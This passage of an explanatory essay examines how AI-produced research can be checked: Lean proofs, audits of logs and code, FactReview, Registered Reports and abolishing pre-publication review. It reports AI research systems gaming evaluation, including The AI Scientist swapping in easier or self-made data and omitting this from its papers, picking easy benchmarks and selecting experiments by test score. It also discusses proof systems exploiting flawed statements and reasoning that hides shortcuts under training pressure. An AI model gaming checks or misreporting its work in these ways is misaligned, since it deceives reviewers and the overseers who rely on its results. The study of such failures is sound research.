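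These experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. But their criticisms were specific. Both thought the experiments were poorly justified and the writing hard to follow. When GPT-5.6 Sol, another model from 2026, tried one of the questions, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

The records showed no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent evidence. Claude began with ambitious claims and dropped them when early tests failed, although the tests were often too small to justify giving up. It also stopped with more than half of its budget unused. These look like failures of judgement. But two clean papers are weak evidence that the model never fabricates. If it fabricated in 31% of papers, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6's papers failed to match their code or data, there would still be about a 48% chance that both papers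 were clean.

Claude sent its drafts to automated reviewers, including a copy of itself that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance in up to 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that human experts later made. Claude mostly responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Seeking approval made the claims more cautious but the research no more significant, and one expert complained that the text was "dense and heavily hedged".

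The caveats did not always prevent overclaiming either. One paper tested a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect unfamiliar data and found that they failed. It then concluded that no such method would help, which the expert called "a huge leap".

Drawing cautious conclusions can also be a way of seeking approval. Some of the researchers working with Kirgis argued that settling early for a negative result resembled gaming the task, because it was an easy way to finish a paper. Zhang and colleagues noticed that automated reviewers gave papers credit for being honest about negative results, which Zhang's group thought human reviewers would not count as a strength. A system that learned to please such reviewers might therefore run experiments that were unlikely to find anything and report the results honestly.

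## Making approval depend on direct checks

When Wen et al. rewarded a model for correct answers instead of convincing ones, it became more accurate. Journals and developers could similarly make approval depend on a direct check, so that a convincing but false claim would not be approved if it failed. How well this works depends on how much effort the check takes and how decisive its evidence is. You et al. combine the two by dividing effort by decisiveness, which they rate from 0 to 1. A one-hour check with a decisiveness of 0.1 then scores the same as a ten-hour check that settles the question. Experts may need months to check a long mathematical proof, but the outcome is nearly decisive. Rerunning a simulation may take minutes but settle very little if the simulation is a poor model of the real world.

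### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical arguments written in a formal language. In Lean, the one OpenAI uses, a person or an AI model writes the definitions, the theorem and then a proof in very small steps. For example, the formal version of "the sum of two even numbers is even" states that if a = 2m and b = 2n for whole numbers m and n, then a + b = 2k for some whole number k. The proof supplies k = m + n and cites the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A small core program, the kernel, confirms that the rule is available, that it applies and that the last line matches the theorem. If a step is missing, Lean does not accept the proof as complete, however well someone has explained the argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, describes the aim as taking expertise and persuasion out of the process.

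In October 2026 OpenAI's models used this method on the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Roughly, the conjecture is that a wave is smoother when averaged over time than it can be at a single moment. The models found a proof on 18 October and translated it into Lean the next day. OpenAI published both versions in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

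This kind of approval can stay reliable even under very heavy optimisation. Lean should reject every wrong proof, even if an AI system submits a million of them. By contrast, the automated reviewer built for The AI Scientist passed about half of the papers that a conference had rejected. Developers can therefore use Lean as the judge in reinforcement learning. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* explains that reinforcement learning suits mathematics because answers are clearly right or wrong, and works less well in fields such as philosophy and creative writing.

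The main drawback used to be that experts took a long time to translate proofs into formal language. In September 2026 Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. Quanta Magazine reported that by November the same work took 30 hours. Formalisation also reveals errors that ordinary review missed. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, the company Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, so the theorem still holds.

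### What an accepted proof leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what its author intended. Small conventions can change the meaning. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem that uses subtraction carelessly may therefore be true in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic. A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case anything follows from them and the proof is worthless.

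An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs could exploit such mistakes if it also wrote the statements. One remedy is for people to settle the statement before the system starts. This is much less work than checking the proof, but it takes expertise and does not happen automatically. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

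A formal proof may also cover only part of what a paper claims. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, meaning a different notion of which functions on it are smooth. One such space is enough to refute the conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the accompanying papers also claim there are infinitely many. A reader told only that Lean had checked the work might assume it had checked both claims.

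Results without formal proofs still depend on human readers to check them. In its notes on the October release, OpenAI warned that some of these results "could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

Lean doesn't measure significance, because it accepts any correct proof, even of a trivial theorem. The October results mattered because of how people had chosen the problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, most of which mathematicians had cared about for years, so a correct answer was likely to interest somebody. A system free to choose its own theorems could gain approval by proving large numbers of uninteresting ones.

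A result also matters partly because of what people learn from it. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, had studied games whose players share quantum entanglement, and how quickly their chance of winning many copies at once falls as the number of copies grows. He proved a weaker result in 2016, and OpenAI's model later proved the stronger one. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct because of the Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. He found the summary of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by The New York Times, compares AI that solves problems without anyone gaining from them to machines that lift weights for you at the gym.

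Other critics object to how OpenAI publishes its results. *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Howlett) reports that some mathematicians accused the company of research misconduct over ten results it released in August. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release and complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. According to *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* (Сизов, 2026), OpenAI kept testing its models on hard open problems after an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study had recommended that companies stop. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains about missing information on the method and its failure rate, and writes, "This would never pass peer review." The missing details do not make a checked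 theorem less certain, but people need them to judge how well the system would do on other tasks.

The complaint that nobody asked for the results is weak, since mathematicians have rarely waited for permission to prove something. The concern about understanding is more serious. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) rejects the Association's position but wants to keep human understanding central, and expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them. OpenAI has partly accepted this point. It calls its later manuscripts "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it also promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI-produced results. Proof checking protects correctness very well, but people still have to do the slow work of finding out what a proof teaches.

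### Checking the record of an experiment

Experiments have no equivalent of Lean's kernel, but a reviewer can inspect how an automated research system reached its results. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, for four flaws:

- Inappropriate benchmark selection: choosing easy datasets that make a method look good.
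- Data leakage: using the test data during training.
- Metric misuse: reporting whichever measure of success is most flattering.
- Post-hoc selection bias: trying several methods on the test data and reporting only the best.

Luo and colleagues invented a task that no model could have seen in its training data. A program must work out whether a sequence of coloured shapes satisfies a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles. Because they controlled the data, they could design a separate test for each flaw.

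Each system chose four benchmarks from a list of 20 datasets that varied in difficulty. Without further information, The AI Scientist chose evenly across five levels of difficulty. When it could see the best score that earlier methods had supposedly achieved on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%. Agent Laboratory mostly picked the first four on the list, regardless of which datasets they were.

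To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong answer. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had used the test answers. The AI Scientist reported more than 97% in four of its 20 runs. In those runs it had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with data it generated itself, rather than using the test answers. Its papers sometimes left this out, so a reader would have seen an excellent score and had no reason to suspect that it came from a different test.

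Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist consistently chose the more flattering of two equally valid measures. Agent Laboratory's choice depended partly on which measure the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist sometimes reported neither.

Post-hoc selection was the clearest problem. The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory both use a language model to choose which experiment to develop or report, and that model has access to the test results. Luo and colleagues gave it five experiments ranked from best to worst, then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the best training results had the worst test score. After the swap, The AI Scientist's rate of choosing the experiment ranked last rose from 0% to 49%, and Agent Laboratory's rose from 1% to 10%. When an experiment is chosen by its test score, that score includes error in its favour.

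Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash (a Google model from 2025), could detect these flaws. For each flaw, they gave it 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without. The table shows how often it was right.

| Flaw | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
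| Post-hoc selection bias | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did no better than chance, partly because of how Luo and colleagues built the test. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted these flaws by hand. For leakage, they changed the code and the logs, which left few clues in the paper. But real leakage can be just as hard to spot in a paper, and the logs also helped the auditor detect flaws that the systems had produced themselves.

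An accuracy of 74% is still too low for automatic rejection. With the logs and code, the auditor caught 78% of flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of sound ones. If one paper in ten had a given flaw, only about 22% of the papers it flagged would have that flaw. A person would have to check each flagged paper, which is the method's main burden apart from storing the logs. A stronger model would probably do better.

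Authors could also tamper with the logs, since they supply them. Developers might unintentionally make the logs misleading by training a system to satisfy the auditor. Google accidentally penalised a model's visible reasoning, and fewer of the model's shortcuts then appeared in it. Inspecting the logs helps ensure that results are correct as long as nobody has optimised the logs themselves. It does little to ensure that results are significant, although an auditor may notice that a system tested its idea only on easy problems.

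### Running the code

A reviewer can go further and run the experiment again. Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, built a system that does this for individual claims:

1. It reads the paper, checks the references, and lists each claim that someone could verify separately.
2. It compares the claims with earlier literature, reworks derivations, and checks whether the code and the experiments match their description.
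3. If a claim depends on a result that only a run can confirm, it runs the authors' code in an isolated environment. It may repair file paths or missing software but not the experiment.
4. It labels each claim supported, flawed, questioned or unverified, and links the label to the evidence.

A run counts as evidence only if it uses the same data, measure and model as the claim. FactReview leaves the decision to accept or reject to the human reviewer and makes no recommendation.

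One paper described a program that generates pictures of cities from written instructions. FactReview ran it twice on the same scene, first with the instruction "university campus" and then with "industrial district". Both runs produced images, but the program had passed identical descriptions to its image generator, so the instruction had made no difference. A reviewer who looked only at the paper's pictures could not have discovered this.

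Yue and colleagues tested FactReview on 300 papers whose claims human annotators had judged. It labelled 6.8% of the doubtful claims as supported, compared with 15.3% for Codex, a general AI agent with the same instructions and budget. But FactReview was also more cautious about sound claims, recognising slightly fewer of them (77.6% against 81.7%).

Most of this benefit came from examining the papers systematically rather than from running code. Only 28 of the 300 papers had code. FactReview completed at least one experiment for 14 of them and got valid evidence about a claim for eight. Turning off code execution raised the share of doubtful claims it supported from 6.5% to 8.0% among those 28 papers. Turning off its check of the experimental design raised the share from 6.8% to 12.7% across all 300.

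FactReview also helped human reviewers. Ten master's and doctoral students reviewing 36 papers found an average of 5.6 problems per paper in 96 minutes on their own, and 9.4 in 25 minutes with a FactReview report. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the annotators who drew up the list of claims started from those FactReview had extracted. A student who noticed a real problem outside that list might have got no credit for it.

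FactReview costs little for what it provides. Its AI model costs about $3.20 per paper, and the total per paper is $14.40 when an experiment runs to completion. At the lower price, a conference the size of ICLR 2026 could check all 19,525 submissions for about $62,000. But FactReview had an hour and one graphics processor per paper, which is far too little to repeat the training of a large model, let alone a clinical trial.

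Repeating a calculation repeats any bias in it. If an author runs 20 analyses and submits the code for the one that worked, the code will give the published number every time. Authors may also withhold their code, which leaves their claims unverified. If a conference treats unverified claims as leniently as supported ones, authors with something to hide are better off sharing nothing. Checklists can't replace running the code either. You et al. mention an AI assistant that NeurIPS tested in 2024 to help authors complete a checklist on research practices. Compliance improved, but authors could satisfy the assistant with invented justifications.

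### Research aimed at a measurement

Research can also aim at a direct measurement from the start. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, a study of AI agents working as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In *TASTE*, by contrast, AI models were poor at judging which safety proposals were worth pursuing. The agents in Chen's study did not need that judgement to get started, because people had already chosen the problems and the measures of success.

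A higher honesty score could mean that a model has become more honest, or only that it behaves better on the questions used to measure honesty. Researchers can check this with held-out tests, which play no part in developing or choosing a method. If the winning method scored well partly by luck, as the top-scoring of 100 papers might, that part of its advantage will disappear on new questions of the same kind.

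Fresh questions cannot reveal every problem. If a model learned to avoid phrases that the measure counts as deceptive, it would do well on any number of similar questions. Researchers would have to look for deception in a different setting to detect this, such as a long task with no obvious question about honesty. The agents' success is good evidence that their results are correct only to the extent that their gains persist in both kinds of test. The second kind takes more work to build, and a test is no longer held out once researchers have used it repeatedly to choose between methods. The significance of the results depends on the people who chose the ten failures, and a failure that nobody knows how to measure would not have been on the list.

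### Accepting a study before its results exist

Journals can also stop authors from winning approval with a lucky result by deciding whether to publish before there is a result. In a Registered Report, authors submit their research question, methods and planned analysis to a journal before collecting data. Reviewers can ask for a larger sample or a better control while the authors can still make the change. If the reviewers are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result. After the study is done, reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and that their conclusions fit the data. Authors can add analyses they did not plan, but have to label them as unplanned.

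This changes what authors gain from a positive result. Nosek and colleagues wrote in 2012 that over 90% of published results in psychology were positive, and listed ordinary decisions that help produce them, such as stopping data collection as soon as an effect appears. Scientists can easily justify these decisions to themselves because each can be reasonable in some circumstances. They have much less reason to justify them when publication is guaranteed.

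In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Self-selection could explain some of this difference. Scientists may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, and those who are confident of a positive result may prefer an ordinary journal, which will publish it without making them wait for a review of their plan. Scientists may also choose the format to repeat a finding they suspect is false. Many of the Registered Reports were replications, but the rate of positive results was still only about half among those testing new hypotheses.

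But self-selection cannot easily explain the 96%. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, studies with 80% power, a common target, would have supported only about 80% of them. Reaching 96% would require nearly all the hypotheses to be true and nearly all the studies to have more power than psychologists usually achieve. Some negative results must have gone unpublished, or authors must have turned them into positive ones. The 44% is what we would expect if about half of the hypotheses were true, power were 80% and the false positive rate were 5%.

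A lower rate of positive results does not prove that the studies are better. In *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports compared with the standard publishing model*, Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) had 353 researchers evaluate 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers. On a difference scale from −4 to 4, Registered Reports scored about one point higher for methodological rigour and 0.66 higher for overall quality. The two kinds of paper scored about the same for novelty and creativity, which is some reassurance that the format does not make research duller. However, these ratings are also a form of approval, and researchers who choose the format may be more careful anyway. Replicating both kinds of paper would be a better test of whether Registered Reports are more often correct.

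The format mainly protects correctness, but it also makes room for studies whose results would matter either way. Nosek and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of journal editors agreed that their policies did not mention replications among the research they encouraged. A journal that judges studies by their questions instead of their answers has less reason to reject a replication as uninteresting. But reviewers have to estimate significance without seeing any results, and their first impressions of AI research ideas were poor predictors of how the ideas turned out.

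The protection delays research, because authors cannot start collecting data until reviewers approve the plan. The delay is a serious problem for a student on a short contract or a scientist studying an epidemic. Approving plans in advance also suits exploratory work badly, because nobody can plan the analysis of something they do not yet expect to find. A dishonest author can collect the data first and then submit the analysis that worked as if it were a plan, though dated records of data collection make this harder. An author can also stay within the rules and propose a safe study of a question that reviewers like.

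### Ending review before publication

Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright (2021), in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, would remove the reward for pleasing reviewers by abolishing review before publication. Scientists would put papers online when they thought them ready, as many mathematicians and physicists already do. Other scientists would criticise them in public, and journals could still pick out the best of what had appeared. Heesen and Bright argue from consequences:

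1. Review before publication has definite costs. It delays the sharing of results, and it takes up time that reviewers could spend on their own research.
2. There is little good evidence that it sorts papers accurately or catches fraud, so science would lose little of either without it.
3. On present evidence, then, abolishing it would do some good and no clear harm.

The arsenic paper and the low detection rates for errors planted in manuscripts support the second step. But weak evidence that review helps doesn't show that it has no benefit, and nobody has made the comparison with rejected papers that would show how much it helps. Heesen and Bright's conclusion is reasonable only if the likely savings outweigh that uncertainty.

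They consider the worry that outsiders would lose a guarantee of quality. A doctor or a journalist often cannot judge a paper and relies on its having passed review. The guarantee is already poor in some fields, since about half of the published claims tested in SCORE failed to replicate, and people might be better off knowing this. But doctors would still need some way to choose among thousands of papers, and even weak review may help them do so.

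A second worry, which Heesen and Bright also take seriously, is that famous scientists would get even more of the attention. Without reviewers obliged to read a paper, an unknown author may get no readers, and public criticism removes the protection of anonymous submission. This matters particularly for significance, because the unconventional work that reviewers now mark down might instead go unread.

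Defenders of abolition can answer with *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, in which Marcus Arvan, Bright and Heesen argue that open discussion would bring more reviewers to each paper on average, and that larger groups tend to judge better. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of being right and they judge independently, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. The advantage shrinks if reviewers share assumptions, as the scientists who counted 48 chromosomes did. Even if the average number of reviewers rises, a few papers could get hundreds of comments while most get none.

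Automated research makes this problem worse. If systems like FARS become common, readers could not give 25 opinions on each paper. They would have to use titles, names and automated scores to choose what to read, and all of these are easier to optimise than a careful expert's opinion. Authors would also compete for attention, and findings that fail to replicate have tended to attract more citations than those that do replicate.

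Abolishing review before publication would not make approval depend on direct checks. Former reviewers could use the time they saved to replicate results or run code, but scientists get little credit for such work now, and they would need a better reason to do it than having spare time.
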